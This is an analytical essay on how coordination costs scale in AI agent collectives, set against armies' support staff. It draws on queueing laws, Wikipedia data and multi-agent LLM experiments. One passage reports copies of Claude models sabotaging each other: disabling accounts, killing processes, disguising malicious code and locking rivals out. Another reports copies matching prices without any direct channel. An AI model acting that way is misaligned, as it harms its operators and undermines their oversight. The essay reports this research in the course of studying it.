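Under Amdahl's law, an extra member may add nothing to output but never reduces it. Gunther's universal scalability law adds overhead for every pair of members. It gives the output of n members, relative to that of one, as n / (1 + σ(n − 1) + κn(n − 1)). Here σ measures contention, the time members spend waiting for something that only one can use at once, and κ measures the overhead of cross-checking, or keeping each member's version of the work consistent with everyone else's. When κ is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law.

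Gunther derives the formula from a queue, using the example of one repairman who looks after many machines in a factory. Suppose each member works alone for 19 minutes and then needs a shared resource for one minute, so σ is 1/20. Gunther shows that Amdahl's law describes the worst case, in which all members need the resource at the same moment. Twenty members would then do the work of about ten. If they took turns so that nobody had to wait, they would do the work of 20, but no larger group could do better, because the resource can serve only one member a minute.

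The cross-checking term makes output peak and then fall as n grows. Dividing the formula's top and bottom by n leaves a denominator of (1 − σ)/n + κn plus a constant. The denominator is smallest, and output highest, when n equals the square root of (1 − σ)/κ. With σ = 0.05 and κ = 0.0001, output peaks at about 97 members, who do the work of about 14.

| Members | Output with contention only | Output with contention and cross-checking |
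|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 97 | 16.7 | 14.4 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.0 | 0.01 |

A million members would produce a hundredth of what one produces alone. Output would peak at a million members only if κ were about one in a trillion, and even then contention would limit the group to the output of 20 members working alone. Without contention, the same group would do the work of 500,000.

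A group of a million wouldn't work this way, because its members would stop checking with everyone long before it grew that large. Gunther compares the cross-checking term to Brooks's law, which has the same weakness as a description of large organisations. The term fits a team whose members all change the same thing, such as records in one database. Gunther gives parallel text search as a case where both costs are close to zero.

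The table also shows that a small trial is a poor guide to a large group. At ten members the two columns differ by less than 1 percent, so someone who tested only ten might easily miss the overhead that severely hampers a group of a thousand. Engineers estimate σ and κ by fitting the formula to measurements. *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* argues for also studying systems beyond their peak, which hardly anyone except Gunther had done.

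### Duplicated effort

Members can also waste effort by duplicating each other's work, even if they never communicate. Economists who model research often treat the useful effort of n researchers as n^λ, where λ is between 0 and 1. The growth economist Charles Jones introduced this exponent into models of research in the 1990s. A λ of 1 means no duplication. At 0.75, doubling the number of researchers raises useful effort by 68 percent, and at 0.5 by 41 percent.

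Models of economic growth and of automated research commonly set λ, the exponent on the number of researchers, between about 0.5 and 0.8. With λ at 0.75, a million researchers do the work of 31,600, so about 97 percent of their effort is wasted. At 0.5 they do the work of 1,000, and at 0.9 the work of 251,000. Changing λ by 0.1 changes the output of a million researchers about fourfold.

The evidence for any particular value of λ is weak. When economists compare the number of researchers with technical progress over decades, the data combine two effects: researchers duplicate each other's work, and new ideas become harder to find. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year and technology by 2 percent. These rates are consistent with no duplication (λ = 1) if each 1 percent of progress makes further progress 2 percent harder. They are equally consistent with λ = 0.5 if each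 1 percent of progress makes further progress 1 percent harder. Economists can therefore estimate the ratio of the two effects from steady growth, but not either effect separately.

A single exponent also probably doesn't hold at every size. Suppose many researchers attempt the same problem independently, and each has a 10 percent chance of solving it. With ten researchers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 percent, or 6.5 times the chance with one, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.8. With a hundred, success is almost certain, but that is only 1.5 times the chance with ten, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.2. Extra attempts are therefore useful at first but eventually almost entirely wasted. Less effort is wasted if the group can spread itself across more problems.

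In Trammell's model, more researchers add nothing once the group runs short of ways to divide and recombine the work, whereas under a power law, n^λ, they always add something.

### Effort and time

These models don't all measure the same kind of cost, so their results can't simply be added together.

| Model | What it measures | Result for a million members |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone talks to everyone | Effort spent on talking | 500 billion links |
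| Hierarchy with a span of 8 | Effort spent on managing | 12.5% of everyone manages |
| Garicano's problem-solvers | Effort spent on answering questions | 11% of everyone manages |
| Loss of 5% at each of 7 layers | Effort lost on the wrong work | 30% lost |
| Duplication with λ = 0.75 | Effort lost on repeated work | 97% lost |
| Amdahl's law with σ = 0.05 | Time taken to finish a fixed job | 20 times as fast as one member |
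| Gunther's law with κ = 0.0001 as well | Output in a given time | 1% of one member's output |

Misdirected and repeated work looks like tooth in any count of people or tokens, because the members doing it are working on the task. Token counts don't include waiting, but waiting still costs an army money because it must feed idle soldiers.

### A test on Wikipedia

Wikipedia records every edit, so researchers can use it to test these ideas on real groups of very different sizes. Yoon and colleagues used English Wikipedia's edit histories up to January 2022. They measured each article's size by the number of people who had ever edited it, and looked at how several kinds of coordination grew with that number.

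Contributors coordinate by arguing on an article's talk page and by reverting, or undoing, each other's edits. On the article about the record producer Phil Spector, for example, they debated how much weight to give his music versus his crime. Administrators, who have powers that ordinary contributors lack, step in when a dispute escalates. Automated programs called bots enforce simple rules and remove obvious vandalism.

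Yoon and colleagues fitted each kind of activity to a power of the number of contributors. The last column shows what each exponent means in practice.

| Activity | Exponent | Growth when contributors increase tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Edits | 1.01 | about 10 times |
| Talk-page length and reverts | about 1.3 | about 20 times |
| Administrators' activity | about 0.9 | about 8 times |
| Bots' activity | about 0.7 | about 5 times |

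Discussion per contributor therefore doubles each time the number of contributors grows tenfold, while supervision and automated rules take less per contributor. By the fitted curves, contributors undo about 7 percent of edits on an article with 100 contributors, 14 percent with 1,000 and 29 percent with 10,000. At about 642,000 contributors, reverts would equal edits and the article would make no progress. Yoon and colleagues call this a potential collapse, but their largest article, on George W. Bush, has far fewer contributors, and nobody knows whether the curve continues that far.

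Some reverts remove vandalism, which is closer to defence than to coordination, and famous articles attract more vandals. Growth in talk pages also varied by subject, with an exponent of about 1.1 for articles on mathematics and everyday life and about 1.5 for history, philosophy and religion. Part of the apparent effect of size may therefore come from contentious subjects attracting many editors.

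Yoon and colleagues mapped who mentioned whom in the edit histories and found that contributors interact mostly within clusters. The number of clusters grew roughly as n^0.7, so the average cluster size grew as n^0.3. If everyone in a cluster interacts with everyone else in it, each cluster has about (n^0.3)², or n^0.6, interactions, and n^0.7 clusters have n^1.3 in total, which matches the exponent they measured for discussion and reverts. This calculation applies Brooks's formula within each cluster, but Yoon and colleagues chose the density of contact within clusters to match the result and did not observe it directly.

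If this pattern held for a million members, there would be about 16,000 clusters of about 63 people. That would require far fewer links than the 500 billion needed to connect every pair, but the number of people each member coordinates with would keep growing with the group, unlike in a hierarchy with a fixed span. Wikipedia's volunteers choose their own tasks, and an organisation that assigns work might keep the clusters small. Yoon and colleagues suggest comparing their results with companies and governments, which they did not study.

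The number of administrators and bots grew almost in proportion to the number of clusters, which suggests that they supervise groups rather than individual exchanges. Yoon and colleagues also propose that contributors turn settled disputes into rules, so fewer later disputes need an administrator. In their model, supervision per person falls with size only if this learning is strong enough. For that to happen when everyone in a cluster interacts with everyone else, the number of settled cases the cluster learns from must grow faster than the square root of its number of interactions.

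Automated enforcement seems to matter a good deal. According to a study that Yoon and colleagues cite, the number of reverting edits nearly doubled when ClueBot NG, a program that removes vandalism from Wikipedia, broke down. As articles age, their coordination also shifts from discussion towards bots and rules. Contentious articles attract more of every kind of coordination, so the raw figures show no simple trade-off between enforcement and conflict. After separating out this effect, Yoon and colleagues find that articles with more supervision and automated enforcement than their size would suggest have less arguing and reverting.

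## Which burdens copying removes and which remain

Coordination is only part of an army's tail. Much of the rest exists because soldiers have bodies, families and careers, and because each one has to learn the job separately. Software has none of these needs, so an AI collective can do without much of this support. In the hypothetical force of 100 at its remote post, copying would remove much of the work of the 55 people in logistics and life support but leave most of the work of the 20 in headquarters.

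### The tail, item by item

The table sorts the main jobs in an army's tail, most of them from McGrath's list, by what copying does to them.

| Job in an army | With copies | What an AI collective has in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting and basic training | Goes, after the first time | One training run for all copies |
| Replacing losses | Goes | Restarting from a saved state |
| Medical care, housing, leave, recreation | Goes | Nothing |
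| Pay and personnel records | Mostly goes | Usage accounts and lists of what each copy may access |
| Food and fuel | Changes | Electricity and cooling |
| Repair and spare parts | Changes | Swapping out failed chips and cables |
| Bases and their staff | Changes | Data centres and their staff |
| Transport and fixed communications | Changes | Networks and storage |
| Guards and military police | Changes | Protecting the weights and limiting what copies can do |
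| Intelligence | Stays | Searching, reading and testing |
| Giving orders and reporting back | Stays | Assigning tasks and reading results |
| Fitting units' work together, inspection | Stays | Merging and checking |

Copying eliminates life support jobs, but these never exceeded 13 percent of a deployed force in the cases where McGrath could count them separately. Most support work is supply and repair, which copying shifts to machinery.

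Replacing losses can take a large share of an army. Of the 42 American divisions in France in 1917 and 1918, McGrath finds that only 30 fought at the front. The Army turned six of the others into depots that processed replacements and broke up five more for their men, so about a quarter of its divisions went to replacing losses in the rest. In peacetime, nearly a quarter of recent US Army recruits leave within their first two years, according to *The Army Is Losing Nearly One-Quarter of Soldiers* (2025), a report on Military.com. The Army therefore has to enlist about four people to have three after two years. An AI collective that loses a copy to a crash can start another from a saved state in minutes, and loses only what the copy had learned since the last save.

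### Training and rotation

At any moment some soldiers are in training, on the way to a new post, in hospital or in military prison. The US Army counts them in a separate account called Trainees, Transients, Holdees and Students, and the Department of War's manpower report also counts people in units separately from those in an "individuals account". Critics say the Army's account uses up soldiers who could staff more units. *TTHS Is Not a Four-Letter Word*, an essay from the Association of the United States Army, grants that this is technically true but calls the account an investment in trained soldiers.

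The account has usually held about 13 percent of the active Army. New recruits probably make up less than half of it. If 60,000 people enlist in a year and each spends five months in training, 25,000 are in training on an average day, which is 5.5 percent of an army of 454,000. The others in the account are mostly on later courses or between postings.

Rotation takes many more people than training does. Suppose 13 of every 100 soldiers are in the account and, by the two-at-home rule that Lake cites, a third of the other 87 are abroad. Then 29 are in the theatre, and if 35 percent of those are combat troops, about ten fight. Copies don't need to go home and rest, so with the same mix of jobs all 100 could be in the theatre and 35 would fight. Ten percent is close to the 11 percent of the active Army that was fighting in Iraq in 2005, but the match is partly luck, because the Army also had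 troops in Germany and Korea and often sent units back abroad sooner than the rule allows.

Almost none of the saving on training and rotation shows up in a theatre count. McGrath finds that a quarter to two-fifths of a deployed force fights, but the deployed total excludes recruits in training and brigades resting at home. Adjusting a theatre ratio of 1 to 3 because AI doesn't need training or rotation would therefore subtract people the ratio never included.

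Copying also makes more training worthwhile. Dwarkesh argues that a firm could sensibly give its AI workers the equivalent of several doctorates, because the cost is spread across thousands of copies. Hanson (2016) makes a similar point in *The Age of Em* about "ems", software emulations of particular human brains, which employers would train once and copy many times. He expects employers to want trainees whose productivity varies widely, presumably because they can copy the best one, whereas an army that identifies its best mechanic still has to train all the others.

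If training a model costs $1 billion, each copy's share is $143 when 7 million copies work at once and $1 million when only a thousand do. The saving from copying therefore depends on the size of the collective, and a small one that had to pay for its own model would have a very large training tail.

Developers also keep training new models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which about $2 billion went to running models for users. The rest, more than two-thirds of the total, went to research, experiments and training. By comparison, the Army has an eighth of its soldiers in the training account. The two figures are not quite comparable, because most of OpenAI's spending went towards better models, which is more like designing a new tank than teaching recruits to drive an existing one.

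A new copy still needs briefing. It has whatever the model learned in training, but it knows nothing about its particular job until it reads the instructions, the files and the notes that others have left. If the briefing takes 20,000 tokens and the job another 20,000, half of the copy's effort is tail. For a job of 200,000 tokens, the share falls to 9 percent. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) proposes saving a snapshot of an emulated worker after it has absorbed the background, then copying the snapshot for each short task. Companies that run language models similarly store the processed form of a shared briefing, and some charge about a tenth of the normal reading price to reuse it. This doesn't help when each copy needs a different briefing.

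### Power, chips and buildings

A collective's physical support consists of electricity, cooling, chips, networks and the people who look after them. Engineers measure a data centre's energy overhead by dividing its total electricity use by the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. The Uptime Institute, which surveys data-centre operators, put the average at 1.56 in 2024, so cooling, power conversion and other overhead took 36 percent of the electricity. Google reported 1.09 for its data centres that year, which puts overhead at 8 percent. Companies generally design new AI sites to come closer to Google's figure.

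Chips also fail. While training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and attributed most of them to hardware. The chips still did useful training more than 90 percent of the time. Training is an unusually hard case because all the chips work in step, so one failure can stop the whole run. When copies work separately, a failed machine stops only the copies running on it.

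Some capacity stands idle because demand varies over the day. Over 24 hours in February 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used an average of about 227 groups of eight chips to serve its users, and 278 at the busiest time. That would have left 18 percent of the peak capacity idle on average, but DeepSeek used its spare machines for research when demand was low, which is much harder for an army to do with idle soldiers.

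Together these losses take about a third of the electricity at an efficient site. With Google's overhead, 92 of every 100 units of electricity reach the chips. If failures waste 10 percent of the chips' time and idleness wastes 18 percent of the rest, about 68 units do useful work. With the industry's average overhead, about 47 do. Both figures are pessimistic for a collective of separate copies, which would lose less to failures and could keep its machines busy with other jobs.

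An estimate of a collective's strength should subtract only the losses that its starting figure doesn't already reflect. If it starts from a data centre's power supply, it should subtract the losses from cooling, failures and idle time. Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies starts from computing power, so only failures and idle time need subtracting. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers starts from the tokens that GPT-5 actually produced in a day, which already reflect all three losses, so nothing more needs subtracting.

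Measured in people, the physical tail is tiny. Once built, a large data centre usually employs a few hundred people at most to look after as many as several hundred thousand chips. But the factories that make the chips employ far more people, and others build the power stations and lay the cables. Leaving these workers out is much like leaving the contractors out of the count for Iraq. Counting them is also difficult, because they do most of their work before the collective starts running, and the collective uses the results for years.

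### Crewless aircraft

A machine with no one on board can still need many people to support it. A Predator drone needs no cockpit, oxygen or ejection seat. Yet in 2011 the Los Angeles Times reported that, by the US Air Force's figures, it took 168 people to keep one Predator in the air for 24 hours and 180 for the larger Reaper. An F-16 fighter needed fewer than 100 people for a mission. The drone still needed pilots at a ground station, mechanics to service it and analysts to watch the video it sent back.

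The comparison makes the drone look worse than it is, because an F-16 mission usually lasts a few hours. Someone who works 40 hours covers less than a quarter of the 168 hours in a week, so a staff of 168 means about 40 people on duty at any time. Copies that never sleep would not need the other 128. But the analysts matter more for AI. A drone that can watch a road all day produces far more video than a jet passing over it, and someone has to decide what the video means. A million copies would likewise produce a million copies' worth of reports for someone to interpret.

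Small attack drones in Ukraine fly once and need no mechanic between flights. Three or four people usually operate them: a pilot, a navigator who follows the map and other drones' video, someone who arms and launches the aircraft, and often a driver. If a crew of four launches ten drones a day, it looks very small per aircraft, though only one of the four is flying. By McGrath's rules all four would probably count as tooth, as a gun's whole crew does. Workshops behind the front assemble the drones and change their radios when Russian jamming makes the old ones useless. Much of this work happens in factories and volunteer groups that no military count includes.

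Drones have increased how much a given number of soldiers can do. In 2025 the commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said that they made up about 2 percent of the armed forces and accounted for about a third of the targets hit. The commander had reason to present the unit favourably, and other brigades help find the targets, but even a much smaller advantage would make the drone crews worth the support they need. An AI collective could similarly produce a great deal per human operator while needing a lot of work, by humans or AIs, to direct it and check the results.

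### The case that copies coordinate cheaply

The jobs that remain include coordination work, such as assigning tasks, reporting, merging and checking. Several writers expect copies to do this work with far fewer resources than people need, mainly because copies would want the same things.

Shulman describes emulations that would form "superorganisms", groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Their owner could test a saved emulation thoroughly for loyalty and make any number of copies from it. Experience might change a copy's values, so each would work for a short time before a fresh copy of the same saved state replaced it. Shulman concludes that such copies could solve collective action problems without laws to bind them, and could staff a whole army, bureaucracy and police force with uniform loyalties.

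Nick Bostrom gives a shorter version in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. He argues that large human groups are inefficient because it is nearly impossible to give all their members the same purpose. A "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid this problem. He adds that a billion copies could synchronise their databases periodically, so that each would know whatever any of them had learned in the previous hour.

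*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, a LessWrong post, applies the argument to companies. Human firms stop growing because their coordination costs rise faster than their headcount. The post argues that if every worker were an AI aligned with the chief executive, almost all of those costs would vanish, including the cost of monitoring staff and the losses from employees pursuing their own interests. It defines the costs that would vanish as those "caused by value differences", which does not settle what share of all coordination costs they make up.

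Dwarkesh, who says he is only 25 percent confident in this picture, argues that a chief executive can't oversee 200,000 employees, but copies of the chief executive could replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers and review every piece of work. He also imagines copying whole teams that have worked well together, so they wouldn't need time to get used to one another.

In Garicano's model of hierarchy, managers hold the rarer knowledge. Copying means that giving every worker that knowledge takes little effort, because what one worker learns can be copied to the rest. A worker who is a copy of its manager would have no reason to pass a problem up unless the manager had seen something the worker had not. Layers that exist only to hold rare knowledge would then disappear, while those that gather facts and settle priorities would remain.

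But Dwarkesh also expects many copies to be smaller, specialised models, because deep skill takes up space in a model's weights. These specialists would again need to consult others about anything outside their specialty. He suggests that Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on computing for its central AI executive, because a better strategic decision could be worth billions. If so, an automated firm could choose to spend heavily on its headquarters even though its copies cooperate perfectly.

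Hanson expects ems to trust other copies of the same person more than people trust their families, and managers to run faster than their subordinates, which would let each manager direct more workers. Yet he also expects em firms to have more specific job roles and put more effort into coordination than today's firms do. When coordination is easier, an organisation may take on work that needs more of it.

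Fast managers also save less computing than their smaller numbers suggest. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed. A manager who runs eight times as fast as the workers might direct 64 of them instead of eight, which would cut the first layer of managers from 11 percent of the group's headcount to 1.5 percent. That layer would still use 11 percent of the group's computing, because one fast manager uses as much computing as eight slow ones. The group would still benefit, because a million workers would need four layers of managers instead of seven, and messages would pass through fewer steps where they could go wrong.

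### Shared goals and different orders

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies to Shulman that groups can want exactly the same thing and still coordinate badly, because many other things affect how well they act together. He observes that species and human organisations achieve a lot of loyalty on small scales and much less on large ones. He also argues that property rights, contracts and trade would give copies most of the gains without the effort of keeping their values identical.

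Evidence from armies supports Hanson on the main point, since even perfectly loyal soldiers would need most of the information and orders they get from a headquarters. Some evidence fits the opposite argument. Commanders protested at losing their headquarters, and junior officers sent in false reports. Copies with no careers to protect would presumably do neither. But these problems seem to explain only a small part of the headquarters share, which has stayed near a quarter in several wars.

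The Wikipedia data are stronger evidence for the argument from shared values. With each tenfold increase in contributors, discussion per contributor rose by about a quarter on mathematics articles and roughly tripled on articles about history, philosophy and religion. Vandalism and fame complicate the comparison, but it fits the idea that groups whose members agree can grow with much less discussion.

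Copies of one model can still end up with opposing aims, because what a copy tries to do depends on its instructions as well as its weights. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew about the others. Copies of every model the researchers tested soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and disguised malicious code as another copy's work.

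How these conflicts ended depended on the model. In 120 four-hour trials, copies of Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce 98 percent of the time, sometimes after one copy had locked the others out. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most trials ended by force or without a settlement. Greater ability alone did not make the models peaceful, since the powerful Mythos-class models often locked the others out before negotiating.

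A large collective divides its work by giving its members different orders, and some of those orders will conflict by mistake. This can happen even though nobody sensible would deliberately give three copies contradictory orders, and even if the copies share their aims as well as their character, as Shulman's would. Avoiding such conflicts takes someone at headquarters who knows what all the orders are. The results with Mythos 5 suggest that good judgement in the copies can make these mistakes less harmful, though the copies lost working time before they agreed.

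### What one copy learns

Copies of an AI start out identical, but once they begin work, each learns things that the others can't get from their shared weights. Copying therefore makes a group easy to split up but does little to help it combine what its members have learned. A collective could avoid the problem by giving its copies unrelated tasks, but *AGIs as collectives*, another LessWrong post, points out that copies working to produce new knowledge benefit from being in contact to share it.

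Anthropic tested whether groups of copies can pool what they know. Four copies had to choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, but each copy also had facts the others lacked, and together these favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while groups of the other models did so between 17 and 36 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. A single copy with all the facts was right almost every time. Human groups make the same mistake, because discussion tends to return to what everybody already knows.

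The difference between Mythos 5 and the others could mean better models will solve this problem. It is also a reason to try simpler remedies, such as requiring every copy to list all its facts before anyone argues. That works for four copies with a few facts each, but the reading grows with the group. Suppose each copy writes 30,000 tokens an hour, about the pace of a person thinking, and sends the others a summary one-hundredth as long. With a hundred copies, each must read about 30,000 tokens of summaries an hour, as many as it writes. With a million copies, each must read 300 million.

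Handing over a task can also take more effort than doing it. Anthropic notes that human organisations may spend a long time in meetings before they build anything, because building is expensive. For agents, explaining a task takes about as much effort as doing it, so many small tasks are not worth delegating.

Bostrom's hourly synchronisation would spare each copy from reading the others' summaries if developers could put the new knowledge straight into the weights. In an hour, a million copies would produce 30 billion tokens of work and 300 million tokens of summaries. Developers would train the model on the summaries once and send the new weights to every copy. Training on a token takes a few times as much compute as reading it, so the exchange might take a few percent of the collective's effort, and that share would be about the same for a thousand copies as for a million.

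Sharing what each copy learns is also the least proven part of the case. Today's models learn a new fact much more reliably from a document in front of them than from a little extra training, which can also damage their other abilities. Bostrom says that copies would need standard formats for what they know, and that the first brain emulations would not have them. Hanson doubts that there is an easy way to merge minds that have adapted to different tasks, and warns that a single version good at the average task may be much worse at each one than a specialist. A mistaken lesson would also reach every copy within the hour, so someone would have to check each batch of lessons before it was shared.

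Dwarkesh expects copies to avoid misunderstandings by exchanging their internal representations directly. A footnote to his essay suggests that firms may prefer to have copies communicate in discrete tokens, because a narrow channel forces the sender to compress information into something useful. If they do, each message will leave something out, and the sender will have to judge what the receiver needs, as a staff officer does when writing a report.

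Shulman's way of keeping copies alike makes this problem worse. Replacing copies after a short period of work prevents their values from drifting, but it also discards anything they learned but didn't write down. Hanson calls such short-lived copies "spurs" and estimates that they cut costs by a factor of two or three. The saving comes largely from starting each task with a rested mind, so it may not apply to language models, which don't get tired in the same way.

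### Copies as checkers

Armies inspect work by sending someone who did not do it. A copy is a weaker inspector of another copy's work because it tends to make the same mistakes. In an early version of one Anthropic experiment, 30 copies that started at the same moment had to build a game together, and 18 of them gave their separate code branches the same name. In another, copies that could not communicate all flooded a shared queue in the same way, and in one run the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million job requests. Numbering the copies would easily prevent the name clash, but a mistake that every copy overlooks is harder to fix because none of them knows it is there.

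Uniformity can also help copies act together without talking. Anthropic had several copies sell the same goods in competition, each trying to maximise its own profit. After the researchers closed every direct channel between them, the copies still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. This kind of coordination works when every copy should do the same thing, but dividing a large job requires them to do different things.

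Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how many independent opinions a group of copies provides, using a formula that survey statisticians apply when people in the same sample resemble one another. If ρ is the correlation between any two members' answers, N members are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, thirty copies are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and a million to about 2. Adding copies cannot raise the number above 1/ρ unless the correlation falls as the group grows.

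In one experiment, teams of up to 30 copies answered three kinds of question and revised their answers twice after reading one another's. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, copies of one small model agreed almost completely before any discussion, with a correlation of about 0.97, so thirty copies gave no more variety of answers than one. On free-response mathematics problems, the number of distinct opinions levelled off at about 1.8 when the copies debated, but rose to about 6 when each copy reviewed only its own work.

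Debate added little accuracy either. Having a copy reconsider its own answer raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, and reading other copies' answers changed it by at most three more. On the mathematics problems, copies that read answers to unrelated questions did about as well as copies that reviewed their own work. Most of the benefit attributed to debate among copies of one model therefore seems to come from reconsidering an answer, which one copy can do alone.

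Agreement between copies is harmless when their answers are right, and the correlation between answers doesn't show how often they are. The experiments also used mainly small models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, and a stronger model may make fewer errors. But the measure of whether copies were right or wrong on the same questions also levelled off, and it did so in every model family tested. Copies of a frontier model can still make the same errors as each other, even if they make fewer.

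Mixing different models raised the limit, but changing how many others each copy heard from, or how many rounds they talked for, did not. Mixing weakens the argument for copy clans, because a team drawn from several developers' models gives up the uniform values and shared habits that were supposed to make coordination easy. A collective might use one model for the work and a different one for inspection, as an army brings in inspectors from outside the unit.

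Some work can be checked without a second opinion. A proof checker or a suite of software tests rejects a wrong result however many copies agree on it, and running one takes little compute compared with having a copy read the work. These checks can show whether a program runs or a proof holds, but they are much less help in deciding which program to write or whether two finished parts belong in the same plan.

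## What teams of AI agents spend on coordination

The published measurements of coordination among AI agents come from two kinds of source, and their results differ widely. In controlled experiments, researchers give the same job to one agent and to a small team, then count everything extra that the team uses. This tail is often two thirds of the total or more. Cursor, a company that has run hundreds of agents on one software project, reports how much each role used, and its planning agents usually account for less than a tenth of the tokens. Much of the gap arises because the experiments count the whole tail, while Cursor's figure resembles an army's headquarters share and leaves out the coordination that workers do themselves.

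### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim and colleagues ran the broadest experiment, testing 260 combinations of model, task and team. They used nine models, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six sets of tasks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team with up to four agents. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In a peer team, the agents debated until they agreed. In an orchestrated team, an orchestrator directed the workers. A mixed team also had an orchestrator, but its workers could message each other.

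| Arrangement | Turns per task | Overhead in turns | Success rate | Tokens per success (one agent = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7.2 | | 47% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 37% | 1.6 |
| Peer-to-peer | 26.1 | 263% | 48% | 2.8 |
| Orchestrated | 27.7 | 285% | 46% | 3.1 |
| Mixed | 44.3 | 515% | 45% | 5.0 |

The overhead figures count turns, not tokens, although one sentence in the paper describes them as multiples of the token budget. The researchers gave every arrangement about the same number of reasoning tokens, 4,800 per trial on average. An agent working alone used about 670 tokens per turn, while an orchestrated team spread its tokens over more turns of about 170 each and sent about eleven messages per task.

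The last column shows tokens used per success, calculated from the paper's figures for successes per thousand tokens. An orchestrated team needed 3.1 times as many tokens for each success. Since the token budgets were equal, this count must include tokens outside them, presumably the messages and tool results that agents read. By this measure, about 68 percent of the orchestrated team's tokens were extra, slightly below the 74 percent estimated from turns.

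Whether the extra effort paid off depended almost entirely on the task.

| Tasks | Worst team against one agent | Best team against one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Office work with 16 tools | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing bugs in software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

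The average over all of these is −0.3 percent. In the financial tasks, one agent could read regulatory news while another went through company filings and a third looked at operations. The Minecraft tasks did not divide naturally in this way. To make one wall, a team used one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to make the wall, but only the third agent's work was necessary.

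Orchestrators partly justified their overhead by reducing errors. Single agents lost track of facts they had already established in 16 to 25 percent of cases, compared with about 8 percent for orchestrated teams. Coordination failures, such as misread messages or conflicting assignments, affected 1.8 percent of orchestrated runs. The rate was 12.4 percent for mixed teams, which had an orchestrator but also allowed side conversations between agents, so those conversations brought more confusion than help.

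The journal version was published in July 2026 as *Capable Language Models Can Outgrow the Benefits of Collaboration*. The title refers to a rule of thumb from the data that adding agents tends to make results worse once a single agent solves more than about 45 percent of a set of tasks. The rule was right in 94 percent of 16 further cases. But the statistical term that represents it was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the similarity of results within each of the six task sets. The rule also concerns tasks of fixed difficulty, and people who get a better model usually give it harder work.

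Kim and colleagues also varied the size of the team, up to nine agents. Teams of the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. Their fitted curve predicts 157 turns for a team of ten, or about 16 per agent, compared with 7.2 for an agent alone. The token budget was fixed, so each agent in a bigger team had fewer tokens to think with. A team whose budget grew with its size would not face the same limit.

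### Who assigns the work

Much of a team's overhead comes from deciding who does what. To isolate this, Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of one to five agents twenty small programming jobs, such as writing the functions of a mathematics library. Each team consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. In one experiment the researchers assigned the jobs in advance, and in the other the agents chose their own.

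When agents were assigned jobs, the median team finished 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. When they chose their own jobs, the median team was slower than a single agent, at 0.88 times its speed. The self-organising teams also failed a median of 19 tests along the way, compared with 4 for teams with assigned jobs. Agents silently erased each other's work by editing the same file at the same time, rewrote files a teammate had just finished, or began a function before the parts it needed existed. In some rounds, agents exchanged messages and used tokens without completing anything.

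Letting agents choose their own work had one advantage. When one agent was slow, others could pick up what was left, and the typical wait for the slowest member fell from 2.6 seconds to 1.4. But in these experiments the time saved was far too small to make up for the confusion.

Even when their work was assigned in advance, teams used 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent on chains of 16 jobs that depended on each other, and finished only 1.13 times as fast. When the jobs were mostly independent, speed increased roughly in line with token use. Larger self-organising teams used more tokens than smaller ones but were no faster.

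*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, a 2026 paper, tests how early coordination has to happen, using nine scripted situations in which programming agents get in each other's way. Without coordination, one of the nine ended well. A monitor that warned agents about conflicts raised this to four, and a planner that scheduled the work beforehand raised it to nine. The monitor failed whenever agents worked at the same time, because its warning arrived after the damage. When between 2 and 32 agents rewrote one file together, the number of conflicts was one less than the number of agents, with or without the monitor, and zero with the planner. Because the agents followed scripts, the test shows that a schedule can prevent these conflicts, but not whether a real model would write a good schedule.

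### More agents on the same job

Wu and colleagues had teams of 1 to 32 agents build the same web applications, such as an online shop or a library catalogue, using Kimi K2, a Chinese model. Tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members and then rose, and the researchers call eight the most efficient size. But tokens per agent is a weak measure of efficiency, because it falls even when extra agents contribute nothing, as long as they use fewer tokens than the average. Total tokens rose with every increase in team size, so the smallest team used the fewest tokens to finish an application. Larger teams might still have built better applications or finished sooner, but the comparison of sizes covers only tokens.

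Another experiment compared a team run by a central coordinator with MetaGPT, an older system that assigns agents roles in a software company. The centrally coordinated team completed 84 percent of the required features, compared with 51 percent for MetaGPT, but used four times as many tokens.

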